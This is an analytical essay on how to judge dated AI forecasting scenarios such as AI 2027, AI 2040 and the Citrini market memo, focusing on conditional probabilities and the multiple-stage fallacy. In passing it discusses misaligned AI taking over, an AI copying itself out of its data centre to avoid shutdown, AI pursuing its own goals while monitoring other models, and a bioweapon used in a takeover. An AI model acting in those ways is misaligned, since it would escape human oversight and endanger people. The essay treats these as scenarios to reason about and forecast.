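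Kokotajlo suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to take 20 years or more had found the story about right without noticing how close it came to a takeover. He challenged anyone surprised by this to name a crucial ability that the AI in his story's 2026 lacked even in a weak but fast-improving form. One reader gave a one-in-a-million chance of Dyson swarms (vast fleets of solar collectors around the Sun) within eight years. Asked for other disagreements, ideally about events up to 2026, the same reader doubted that tiny self-copying robots could multiply fast enough, and objected that the escalation was too fast and needed a plan to go perfectly the first time. Neither objection was about a particular event in the published years. The reader could accept all of those years and still reject the outcome they led toward, because the disagreement was about how fast weak abilities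 become strong, and the story stopped before that mattered.

The form of these stories can make an ending seem better supported than it is. Several are written as history, and Gilman, in *Thinking Historically about the Future*, warns that historians often see outcomes as "over-determined" once they know what happened. Even the French Revolution can come to look inevitable, although people living through such events find the future as uncertain as we find ours. A narrator in 2028 or 2040 also knows the outcome, and has no reason to dwell on a treaty that almost passed. Kokotajlo tried to avoid this by writing forwards without choosing an ending first, which an author can't do when the story is meant to illustrate a particular ending.

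### The Citrini essay and the charge of avoiding blame

In the memo from 2028, the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38% and unemployment has reached 10.2%. Three days after the memo appeared, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip in the market might have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Fortune (2026) reported that the memo had "gripped Wall Street" and that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had published a rebuttal.

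News coverage sometimes dropped the disclaimer. The full headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026), "Citrini research: S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028", presents the scenario as a forecast with a deadline.

A sceptic can argue that this arrangement suits the author very well. If shares crash in 2028, people will remember Citrini as the firm that saw it coming. If they don't, Citrini never said they would. Attention is worth money to an investment research firm, and the disclaimer means that no outcome can count against it. (The attention had other costs. In April, Citrini (2026) mentioned receiving death threats over its hypothetical scenarios, "only *semi*-credible ones".)

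The market's reaction is weaker evidence for this complaint than it looks, because investors may have understood the disclaimer. Suppose an investor had given a 38% fall a 2% chance and raised this to 5% after reading about a neglected danger. All else equal, the expected value of the shares falls by 3% of 38%, or about 1.1%. We would therefore expect a small dip if investors took the essay as a warning about an unlikely event. Bloomberg's "may" and "partly" also allow for other causes.

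Critics could check much of the essay before 2028 because it describes the present. Citrini describes how investment firms bought life insurers and used policyholders' savings to fund private loans, including a $5 billion loan behind the 2022 buyout of Zendesk, a customer service software company. The default that follows in September 2027 is invented, but anyone can check whether the loan exists and whether losses on such loans would spread to insurers as the essay describes. Citadel Securities could dispute Citrini's economics immediately. However, the essay makes checking harder than necessary by mixing facts about real companies with invented news attributed to Reuters, the *Financial Times* and Moody's.

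A disclaimer can therefore excuse an author from defending a story's events, but not from defending the mechanism behind them or the choice of this disaster over other possible ones. Citrini wanted readers to be better prepared, but preparing for a disaster makes sense only above some minimum probability. A 38% loss with a 10% chance costs an investor 3.8% on average, while the same loss with a 0.1% chance costs about 0.04%. Both could be described as a "left tail risk", but an investor would need very different portfolios for the two.

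Other authors have protected themselves from criticism in milder ways. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that anyone who later cited his story's errors as evidence of poor judgement should first produce a similarly detailed story they had written that year. This is a fair way to compare storytellers, since someone who made no detailed predictions couldn't get any details wrong. But it would also rule out criticism from anyone who declined to write a story because they thought the details would be guesswork.

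Barak asks readers not to take the year in his title literally, since it could also be 2035 or 2040. A commenter objected that a concrete date lets people find out when a forecaster is wrong and pay less attention next time. The person who replied said they weren't an expert forecaster and didn't pretend to be one, so the commenter was welcome to stop paying attention now. The reply is candid, but it isn't a good answer to the objection, because readers also pay attention to people who don't claim to be expert forecasters.

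### What an unlikely story is good for

The usual reply to the charge of avoiding blame is that an example can be useful without being likely. Governments have relied on such examples for decades. Galison's *The Future of Scenarios* describes how American military planners in the Cold War wrote half-fictional episodes to explore how a nuclear war might start, escalate or be stopped. Congress later required scenarios in which people accidentally break into a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, up to 10,000 years from now. Such a scenario can show that a warning sign in English might not be enough, even if nobody expects it to happen.

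Barak gives a similar reason for considering several bad futures at once. Restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies might prevent a terrorist from misusing it, but it would also concentrate power, which is the danger in another of his scenarios. A reader can see this conflict even if both stories are improbable. But to decide what to do about it, the reader needs to know roughly how likely each danger is relative to the other, which can't be learned from the stories alone.

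Specific stories are also useful because people can test them for consistency. In Laine's story, robotic industry on Mars is growing exponentially and will cover the planet by 2055. A commenter calculated that one square mile of factories would have to double roughly 25 times to cover Mars's surface of about 55 million square miles, and thought one doubling a year was reasonable for technology slightly better than today's. Much more advanced machines might double in a week, like algae. The commenter concluded that the real disagreement was over whether AI would stop improving at around human level or go on to invent such machines. This calculation was possible because the story was specific, and it didn't require knowing how likely the story was.

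### How to make an illustration checkable

Citrini could have kept its story and added one sentence to the essay giving the probability of a whole class of similar outcomes. For example, it might have given a 5% chance (the figure is invented) that by the end of 2028 the S&P 500 would be at least 30% below its 2026 peak and US unemployment would be above 8%, mainly because of AI. That forecast wouldn't depend on details such as whether Zendesk survived. An investor could compare the 5% with the cost of insurance, and a sceptic could offer a bet. A 5% forecast wouldn't be refuted if no crash came, but if an author issued twenty such warnings about unrelated dangers, readers would learn something about the author's reliability from how many came true.

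It is difficult to decide how wide a class of outcomes a story should illustrate. "AI disrupts the economy" will almost certainly come true, but it is too broad to help anyone prepare. Requiring the Zendesk default makes the class so narrow that it almost certainly won't occur. The class should contain the outcomes that warrant the same response, which for an investor means a deep fall in share prices, whichever company defaults first.

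The Centre for Future Generations builds its scenarios from two main questions: whether AI research speeds itself up or reaches a plateau, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings and a section listing its assumptions. Readers can check whether the assumptions hold as the years pass, without waiting for an ending. Probabilities for the answers to the two questions would also let readers compare how likely different classes of futures are.

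An author who warns of an AI takeover can name an early sign and a date by which it should appear, which gives critics something to check years before any takeover. Barak expects that if the world were on the path to AI 2027, people would see signs beforehand. A commenter replied with one possible sign: models behaving in ways that make sense only if they have lasting goals of their own, and the same goals whether doing a task or monitoring another model.

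For a story about one route to a likely ending, the useful numbers are the probability of that ending and the author's estimate for each of the main ways it could be avoided. Kokotajlo supplied some of this in a later note. He said he had expected a takeover in 2027 and gave his median, so that readers who had accepted the story's account of chatbots and propaganda could find out what they had been agreeing to. The note would have helped them more if it had appeared with the story in August 2021.

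## Alternative endings, conditional stories and recommendations

A conditional forecast leaves open whether its condition will be met, so its probability has to be multiplied by that of the condition. If a patient has a 50% chance of having an operation, and a 90% chance of recovering if it goes ahead, the chance of both is 45%:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

A story with several endings contains several forecasts of this kind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 20% chance to an opening in which AI automates AI research by late 2027, the AI is misaligned, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. The forecaster also has views about what the committee will do and what will follow.

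| Committee's decision | Outcome | Chance if the opening happens | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race on (65%) | AI takes over (80%) | 52% | 10.4% |
| Race on (65%) | Humans keep control (20%) | 13% | 2.6% |
| Slow down (35%) | AI takes over (60%) | 21% | 4.2% |
| Slow down (35%) | Humans keep control (40%) | 14% | 2.8% |

This forecaster thinks an AI takeover is 73% likely if the opening happens. The overall chance of a takeover that begins this way is 14.6%, but the chance of a takeover of any kind could be much higher, since AI might also take over after a different opening in 2031 or 2040. A sceptic who gives the opening a 1% chance could still agree with every number in the third column.

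Suppose the forecaster writes up only two of the four rows, the one where racing leads to a takeover and the one where slowing down saves everyone. Readers get one bad ending and one good one, and may assume they are equally likely, although the bad ending is nearly four times as likely. They may also conclude that slowing down works, when the forecaster thinks it fails more often than it succeeds. The good ending requires both that the committee slows down and that slowing down is enough, but readers see only the first as a fork in the story.

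### The two endings of AI 2027

AI 2027 has two endings. The AI Futures Project based the racing ending on what seemed most plausible. It started the slowdown ending from the same branching point, with the same misaligned AI, and asked what would most likely lead to humans staying in control. The slowdown ending therefore shows what it considered the most likely route to a good outcome, which may not be the most likely result of a vote to slow down.

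On AXRP, Filan said he understood that the authors thought the racing ending was more likely, and Lifland didn't dispute it. Neither gave a figure.

Lifland gave several reasons for writing two endings. The team wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions separate it from failure. They also learned something from a version they couldn't write. For a while they tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment takes longer than a slowdown of two or three months, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were, and thought that two would appeal to more people. (In an online discussion about readers' mental health, one author hoped the slowdown ending had helped there too.)

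A second ending shows uncertainty about how the story would end, but not about the opening, because both versions are identical until the committee votes in the autumn of 2027. A reader of both could easily conclude that the outcome is open but the date is settled, which is close to the opposite of what Lifland believed, since his median was 2031.

The slowdown ending also depends on luck. OpenBrain's lead is only a few months, so it can't test its new, safer models thoroughly, but they happen to turn out well. Lifland agreed with Filan that humanity gets luckier than it should at several points, and thought all the authors would accept that nobody in that ending could be very confident of success.

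Harms is harsher in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, where he calls the racing ending the only realistic path in the story and the slowdown ending an exercise in hope, full of "wildly optimistic miracles". He thinks Agent-4 would have foreseen a shutdown and copied itself out of its data centre. He doubts that national leaders would respond to misalignment by building a different kind of AI. They are used to managing people, so he thinks they would probably just ask for better oversight. He also expects that other countries would overtake any one that paused. Harms doesn't object to exercises in hope, and has written one himself, but he wants authors to label them.

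AI 2027 warns that its slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and that the authors don't endorse many of the actions in it, although they do think the committee is right to slow down. It doesn't give the chance that a slowdown like this would work. With that number, a reader could tell whether the ending is a realistic hope or a miracle, and Harms suspects he and the authors disagree about that.

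### Ten endings and no probabilities

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, complained that AI 2027 didn't seriously analyse any alternatives. The second ending is only a partial answer, because it changes nothing before the vote. The AI Futures Project explored many other branches while writing, but AI 2027 has no branch in which, for example, progress stalls in 2026 or the AI is aligned from the start.

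The Centre for Future Generations did write such alternatives. In *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues present its five scenarios, each with two endings. They began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether at least 20 countries agree to binding limits. Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team threw out the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories, which it then revised with the help of 20 experts. (Kokotajlo and Lifland were among them.)

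In the Plateau scenario, the leading AI company bets everything on one enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors leave and AI becomes a useful, fairly ordinary technology. If it succeeds, rivals copy the breakthrough, one of them releases a model that anyone can download, and criminals use it for a wave of hacking. The ending depends on how the run turns out, which readers can only prepare for. In AI 2027, a committee chooses between the endings, and readers can try to influence a decision like that.

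The Centre for Future Generations considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about every possibility and the decisions that lead there instead of asking which was most probable. This makes sense for testing whether a policy would work in very different futures. But the share of bad endings doesn't indicate the chance of a bad future, because the team chose the scenarios partly for relevance. It left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Readers who see ten endings and no numbers may still treat the share of bad endings as a guide to the chance of a bad future, or assume that each ending is about equally likely.

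One of the team's main conclusions is that futures without major disruption are unlikely, though the team gives no figure.

### Disputing the events without the dates

AI 2027's takeoff forecast is conditional on the story's early date for the superhuman coder. One can read the whole story the same way, as its authors' best guess about what would happen if AI progressed that quickly. Someone who expects a superhuman coder in 2035 could still agree with that guess. To disagree, they would have to show that the later events wouldn't follow even if the early date were right.

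In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects advanced AI later than 2027 but sets the debate about timing aside. He objects that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Yet even in the racing ending, the world has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters and virus sensors in buildings.

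Buterin applies this to the bioweapon in the racing ending. He suggests that better air quality could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity, so with these defences the average would fall below one and the disease would die out. The factors are rough guesses, and an AI could design a weapon to get around the defences. But Buterin's argument doesn't require perfect defences, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a high chance of even partly failing.

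He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers with superhuman AI could find the flaws in their code before releasing it, and people's own AI could warn them when another AI is manipulating them.

Buterin acknowledges that all this holds only if the leading AI does not control all of the world's police and security forces, cannot hack every other defence at once, and does not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to resist. In the racing ending, governments have handed most of their authority to AI by 2030. China's AI is also misaligned and makes a deal with the American one, so the second-strongest AI has no interest in installing air filters. Lifland told AXRP that he considers the outcome overdetermined at this stage of the story, and that the bioweapon is just the mechanism the team picked.

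Buterin has a good case against the bioweapon, but it would change the ending only if some powerful AI were still loyal to people. That depends mostly on alignment, and he sets aside the debate about whether superintelligence is dangerous by default.

Buterin's reply shows that critics can dispute the events of AI 2027 without arguing about the year. His point about one-sided progress would be just as strong if every event came three years later. The events are harder to separate from the speed of progress, because the leading AI gets far ahead by improving so quickly. If it improved more slowly, others could keep up and build defences. Buterin himself says his arguments become more convincing the longer AI takes to arrive.

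### AI 2040: Plan A

Soon after AI 2027 appeared, a reader asked the authors for another good ending, based on actions they would actually recommend. The AI Futures Project published something like this in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its six named authors are Thomas Larsen, who led the project, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Alexander, who isn't listed, wrote some of the text and calls it "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten.

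In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the United States and China then agree to slow down. Each country inspects the other's data centres, and companies publish their research. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Kokotajlo calls the reason for writing AI 2040 as a story "scenario scrutiny". In Lawfare's August 2026 podcast *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, he explains that many ambitious plans fall apart once someone works out step by step what carrying them out would involve. This takes a lot of forecasting. Alexander says the team decided that America would make good choices, but required every other country to behave believably, even if that meant trying to thwart America. The story therefore contains both assumptions and forecasts.

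| Claim in AI 2040 | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments don't act | Forecast, conditional on no decisive government action |
| The United States seeks a verified slowdown | Recommendation, which the story assumes America follows |
| China agrees | Forecast, conditional on the American proposal |
| Only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37 | Forecast, conditional on the deal lasting |
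| Superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Goal, and partly a convenience of the plot |

AI 2040 is presented as a recommendation, but events could still prove some of its claims wrong. It would be mistaken if the United States proposed a deal and China refused, but not if the United States never proposed one. The year 2040 is not a firm date, since the plan allows the pause to continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. Alexander, speaking only for himself, writes that people should give the AI systems until 2100 if the systems need that long to be sure.

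The forecast for 2030 describes the future that the plan is meant to prevent. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world is "currently on track for this really scary status quo", in which development takes one year instead of perhaps a decade. Larsen's median year for superintelligence was 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expected superintelligence sooner, but that the team was uncertain about timing and wanted its scenarios to cover different years. This is a better way to choose a date than the one used for AI 2027, because readers are less likely to mistake either of two stories with different dates for the only forecast.

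But the recommendation depends on this date. In the story, the government can wait for an election before making a deal because superintelligence is still more than a year away. If the group's November 2026 forecast is right, a deal made in 2029 could come after the intelligence explosion it was meant to prevent. The plan's schedule would then no longer work, though its goals might still make sense.

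### "Plausible enough to aim for"

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "plausible enough to aim for". Its authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens. Multiplying the 5–20% by the remaining 85% gives roughly a 4–17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe.

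Whether a plan is worth aiming for depends less on its current probability than on how much a campaign would raise that probability and how much good the plan would do. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60% without Plan A and 15% with it, and a campaign raises the chance of Plan A from 10% to 12%. The campaign lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by 2% of 45 percentage points, or 0.9 points. Suppose also that stricter American regulation would only cut the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 50%, but a campaign could raise its chance of passing from 30% to 40%. That campaign lowers the chance of catastrophe by a full point. (Only the 15% comes from Kokotajlo.) Campaigning for a modest plan can therefore reduce risk more than campaigning for an ambitious one, if the modest plan is easier to achieve.

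Kokotajlo has moved partly in this direction. He told Lawfare that he may regret having nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, which may be easier and would make a deal more likely.

A plan worth aiming for also shouldn't leave the world worse off if it fails halfway. Plan A could leave it worse off, because computing power would keep growing during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed, a new race would start with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go even faster. To address this, Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal, for example by putting new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada.

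The 15% figure is also an unreliable guide to what the plan would achieve. It is a conditional probability, so it covers only futures in which the plan happens, and some of the safety in those futures may come from whatever made the plan possible. Governments that agreed to something like Plan A would probably be unusually competent or unusually frightened, and might have avoided catastrophe by other means. The same plan could do much less for governments that adopted it reluctantly and enforced it badly.

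Critics have concentrated on whether those futures are realistic. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept America well ahead would look to Beijing like containment. This objection applies to the weak point in Alexander's rule, which let the authors assume America's agreement. They worked hard to make China's agreement believable, but the story never has to show why a president would accept terms generous enough for China.

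The authors can reply that the 5–20% estimate already allows for an American refusal. Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that, since publication, about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI down, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He found this very encouraging, but a company can support giving governments that power without supporting a treaty that would share its research with Chinese competitors.

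AI 2040 includes shorter scenarios for alternatives to Plan A, from racing ahead to a much longer halt called Plan S. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued for stronger restrictions on research, one of the authors replied that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". The announcement's subtitle calls Plan A the least bad plan the authors currently know of. They are more confident that the world should slow down than that it should do so through Plan A, but most of the story's detail is about how Plan A would work.

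## The objection that every added detail makes a story less likely

A dated story, whether offered as a forecast or a plan, contains hundreds of details, and any of them could turn out wrong. Under the conjunction rule of probability, two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. If there is a 30% chance that AI automates coding by the end of 2027, the chance that it does so and that China also steals an American model is at most 30%, and it is lower unless the theft is certain to accompany the automation.

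For a longer story, the calculation is a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

None of these factors can be above 1, so a new claim either lowers the total or, at best, leaves it unchanged. Critics of dated stories build the following argument on this:

1. A detailed story combines many separate claims.
2. Each claim makes it less likely that the whole story will come true.
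3. Readers don't notice this, and the details may even make the story more convincing.
4. Readers therefore believe the story more than they should.

Yudkowsky (2007) gave an early version of this argument in *Burdensome Details*. If someone describes a future slide into war in which China won't keep to an international control agreement, he advises readers to ask how the storyteller knows it will be China. He also warns that good evidence for one claim in a story can seem to support the whole story.

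He suggests measuring each claim's improbability in bits, with one bit for every halving of the probability. A claim with a 1-in-2 chance has one bit of improbability, and a claim with a 1-in-16 chance has four. If the claims are independent, a story that makes both has five bits, or a 1-in-32 chance. He thinks people mistakenly average the bits instead of adding them, so a plausible detail seems to make up for an implausible one.

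### Marcus's calculation

The best-known use of this objection against AI 2027 comes from Marcus's May 2025 post, *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He calls the story "a house of improbable longshots", which include reliable AI agents, the invention of neuralese, very specific political choices, particular motives in future machines, and humans who lose without fighting back.

He supposes that the story needs eight such conditions, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers extremely generous, and assumes for simplicity that they are independent:

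0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹

That is about 4 in 100 billion. By 2035 in the racing ending, the AI has replaced humanity with tame, human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of its work. Marcus concludes that the chance of this within a decade is "indistinguishable from zero", and that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

Marcus also thinks the presentation hides the problem. He calls AI 2027 fiction "crafted to look like science", with interactive graphs and many citations. Where readers might want to know how Agent-3 works, they get a scene in which the president's advisers hear about it. He finds the timelines supplement thoughtful, but says it shows at most that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027, which is only one of the conditions.

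Another critic argued online that a story's coherence isn't evidence for it. A story persuades when each event follows naturally from the last, but we can learn about the real world from that only if the same causes operate there. Someone could usually also write an equally coherent story with a different ending. AI 2027, for example, has two endings that start from the same committee meeting, and both make sense.

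The charge of false rigour is partly fair, because neither the story's dates nor the most widely shared graph came from the timelines model. But Marcus's own answer has a similar problem. He gives it to four significant figures, as 3.906 × 10⁻¹¹, although he made up both the 5% and the number of conditions.

### The future that happens is also improbable

Suppose eight independent events can each turn out in 20 equally likely ways. There are then 20⁸, or about 26 billion, possible histories, each with a probability of about 4 in 100 billion, which is Marcus's figure. One of these histories is certain to happen, and a story that correctly described it in advance would have had the same tiny probability. A probability this small therefore can't by itself show that a story is a bad forecast.

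Filan similarly told Lifland on AXRP that however the world turns out, it will contain many unlikely concrete events. Lifland, who had described the team's aim as a trade-off between detail and plausibility, agreed.

A reader who wants to know whether to worry about AI needs the probability of all the futures that share the story's main features. Suppose each of the eight events could turn out in 20 equally likely ways, 16 of which would leave the main plot intact. Each event then has an 80% chance of preserving the plot, and the chance that all eight do is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. This is higher than the probability of the exact story only because it doesn't require the future to match the story so closely.

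In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2's weights in February 2027. The plot needs a rival close enough to make OpenBrain afraid to pause, but a theft in June or a Chinese company that caught up on its own would also provide one. *Burdensome Details*, a short text on the Alignment Forum with the same title as Yudkowsky's essay, says that details an author makes no claim about "can be summed over", meaning that the reader adds up the probabilities of every version.

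How much a detail counts against a story therefore depends on whether the author is claiming that detail. An author who offers a story as an illustration may be claiming none of its details. Even the most likely story can have a 4-in-100-billion chance of coming true.

Marcus has a good answer to this, though. He was multiplying the probabilities of what he calls eight "critical enabling conditions", not of incidental details like the month of a theft. If every future resembling AI 2027 needs all eight, allowing for other versions of the story doesn't help, and his argument depends on whether each condition has a 5% chance.

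### Choosing the inputs

The answer depends enormously on that number:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight, if independent |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |

Marcus names several of his eight conditions but doesn't list them all or estimate their probabilities separately. They don't look equally unlikely. A sceptic might reasonably put the chance that humans give up without a fight at 5%, and the chance that AI can do research reliably much higher.

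People who broadly agree about each step can still disagree about the likelihood of the whole story. Few forecasters could defend giving a step in the future of AI a probability of 80% rather than 90%, but over eight steps that difference changes the probability of the whole story from about 17% to about 43%.

The same sensitivity is a reason for storytellers to be careful. Even if each of eight steps is 80% likely, there is an 83% chance that at least one will fail. Marcus's calculation is a poor estimate, but he is right that AI 2027 would have been more useful with a probability for each of its crucial steps.

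### Steps that come together

Multiplying the same average chance eight times is correct only if each step is equally likely whether or not the earlier ones happened. This is doubtful for AI, because many of the steps depend on how hard AI is to improve.

Imagine that there is a 30% chance that we live in a "fast world", where AI is easy to improve and each of eight steps is 90% likely. Otherwise we live in a slow world, where each step is only 5% likely. Within either world, the steps are independent. The chance of all eight is:

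0.3 × 0.9⁸ + 0.7 × 0.05⁸ ≈ 13%

Someone who didn't know which world they were in would give each step an average chance of 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5%, or 30.5%. If they multiplied eight of these together as though the steps were unrelated, they would get 0.305⁸, or less than 0.01%, which is about 1,700 times too low.

The mistake is easier to see one step at a time:

| Step | Chance, if all earlier steps have happened | Chance of a fast world once this step has happened too |
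|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% | 89% |
| 2 | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 to 8 | 90% each | Over 99.9% |

The first step is hard to believe, but once it happens, it is strong evidence that AI is progressing quickly, which makes the remaining steps likely. A forecaster who gives step five a 30.5% chance has forgotten that four surprising things have already happened by that point.

Lifland described a link of this kind on AXRP. He thinks the time until AI fully automates coding is closely related to the time from then to superintelligence, because both depend on how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power and research. If AI fully automated coding within a year, that would mean automating coding had taken relatively little of either, and the later milestones would probably take relatively little too.

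Links like this can't rescue a story from a very unlikely step, because the whole can never be more probable than its least probable part. If all eight of Marcus's conditions really do have a 5% chance, the most that links between them could do is raise the total to 5%. (This would still be more than a billion times his figure.)

Some steps in a story may also do little to make later ones more likely. A reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories, one in which AI improves fairly normally until early 2027 and one in which it suddenly takes over most office work. The reader argued that the first gives little support to the second, because AI can help with individual tasks and still be far from replacing a worker. If so, several early successes would make the next benchmark improvement more likely without making the sudden automation of office work much more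 likely.

Some links make the story less likely. For example, very fast progress might frighten governments into stopping the race, which would make the racing ending less likely when the story's technical steps succeed. The 13% therefore only illustrates how much links can matter. To estimate the real effect, a forecaster would have to work out which steps share a cause.

### Late steps and failed steps

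Marcus writes that if any single step doesn't happen, "the entire scenario falls apart". He also writes that if any of the longshots fails to arrive on time, the timeline moves back. The second claim is a much weaker objection, because a story whose events happen three years later than it predicted may still have the right ending.

Suppose each of eight independent steps has a 40% chance of happening on schedule and a 95% chance of happening eventually. The chance that all eight happen on schedule is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%, while the chance that all eight happen eventually is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A critic who multiplied the on-schedule chances would be right that the schedule is very unlikely to hold, but wrong to conclude that the ending is also very unlikely.

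Much of Marcus's evidence is about deadlines that AI developers have missed, such as the 2012 promise that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. This is a good reason to distrust the dates in AI 2027, and it doesn't depend on multiplying probabilities. But by his own count, driverless cars were operating in about 10 cities in 2025, so they did arrive, though late and on a small scale.

When Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as confirmation that he had been right. He also said that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The conjunction argument can't establish that AGI won't arrive by then, because AGI by 2029 is only one event in AI 2027 and could also happen in many other stories, including ones with no stolen weights and no whistleblower. Even if AI 2027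 had a 4 in 100 billion chance of happening as written, the chance of AGI by 2029 could still be 50%.

However, a long enough delay could change the events as well as the dates. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms recalls Kokotajlo saying on a podcast that he was much less pessimistic about superintelligence if it came after 2030. Extra years would give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to react. A three-year delay might leave most of the technical plot unchanged but make the racing ending less likely.

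### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2007, Yudkowsky advised readers to treat every added detail as lowering a story's probability. His 2016 Facebook post *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which others later republished, warns about people who count too many details. They can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into stages, giving each one a moderate probability, and multiplying.

His main example is an article from August 2015 by Nate Silver, a statistician known for forecasting elections. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through to become the Republican presidential candidate and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

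Yudkowsky blames three errors. First, people forget that each stage's probability should assume that all the earlier stages have happened, and even when they remember, they don't adjust their estimates enough. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and if four steps have happened fast, later ones probably will too. Second, people overlook alternative routes that would skip a stage. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities because these feel overconfident. Someone who never goes above 80% for a stage will give any 20-stage story at most about a 1% chance.

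One election is not much evidence. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a more cautious account on the Alignment Forum, grants that a low forecast for Trump might have been reasonable in advance, since his success surprised many people. It says the probable mistake was the 50% that Silver gave each of the last two stages.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics was to work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that each probability already assumed the earlier steps had gone well, as a footnote explained. He had left out alternative routes because he thought there was only one serious route to revival. He also hadn't been looking for reasons to say no, since he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the overall probability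 had been high enough.

Kaufman accepted that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row and to adjust fully for it. His cryonics estimates implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. A commenter pointed out that if this happened anyway, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make the technology for revival more likely. Probably no one could adjust about 30 separate estimates for possibilities like this.

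Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will become customers. If 10% of visitors click on a product, 20% of those open an account and 25% of those pay, then 0.5% of visitors pay. He says such estimates are much better than guessing the final number directly, and that thinking through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy.

These estimates work because a business can measure each rate among the people who got through the previous step. Nobody can measure how often AI takes over in worlds where it has already automated research and become misaligned. So the website example supports the formula, which is correct anyway, but doesn't show that anyone can supply the right numbers for AI.

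In a later dispute about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used five stages to estimate the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone or permanently takes control. Each probability is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed.

| Possible safeguard | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
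| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 30% |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but pointed out that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. Even if every stage had a 90% chance of going wrong, all five would go wrong only 59% of the time.

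Harms replied that saying each estimate is conditional doesn't make it a good one. He showed how a harmless-looking number can mislead in the other direction. Suppose someone divides the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, because 99% sounds reasonable for a year like 2093. The chance of extinction within the century comes out at 63%. He also thought the five stages left out other routes to disaster, such as gradually losing control to AI without any takeover. (The blogger had a separate 8% for people misusing an obedient AI.)

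The 2.6% is quite sensitive to the estimates behind it. If the three middle chances of failure were 50%, 50% and 60%, the total would be about 11%, and a reasonable person could hold either set of views. Disagreeing about the separate chances is still more useful than disagreeing about an overall guess, because it shows which safeguards each side trusts.

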